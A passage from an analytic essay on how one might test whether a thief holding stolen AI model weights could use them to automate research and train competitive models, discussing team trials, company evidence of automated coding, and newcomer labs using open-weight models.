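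One trial with four teams would not be enough, because one team might be lucky. The researchers would have to count failed runs and wasted chips as well as final scores, since a thief with little computing power would have few chances to try again. They could use an open-weight model in place of a stolen one and train only small models to keep the cost down. But success with small models probably wouldn't show whether a team could train the largest ones, just as the Fullers could not begin a season with their biggest guns.

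Companies may unintentionally provide some evidence of whether AI can do researchers' daily work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. If a company actually ran its research with hardly any people and kept improving its models, that would be strong evidence that AI could do the daily work. It would be weaker evidence that a thief could do the same with a stolen model, because the company would still have its data, code and records of what had failed.

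A more relevant case would be a newcomer that hired nobody from a leading company, used an open-weight model for most of its research, and trained a competitive model from scratch with an ordinary number of chips. One such success would show that this is possible, and several would suggest that a lack of experienced people is no longer much of an obstacle.
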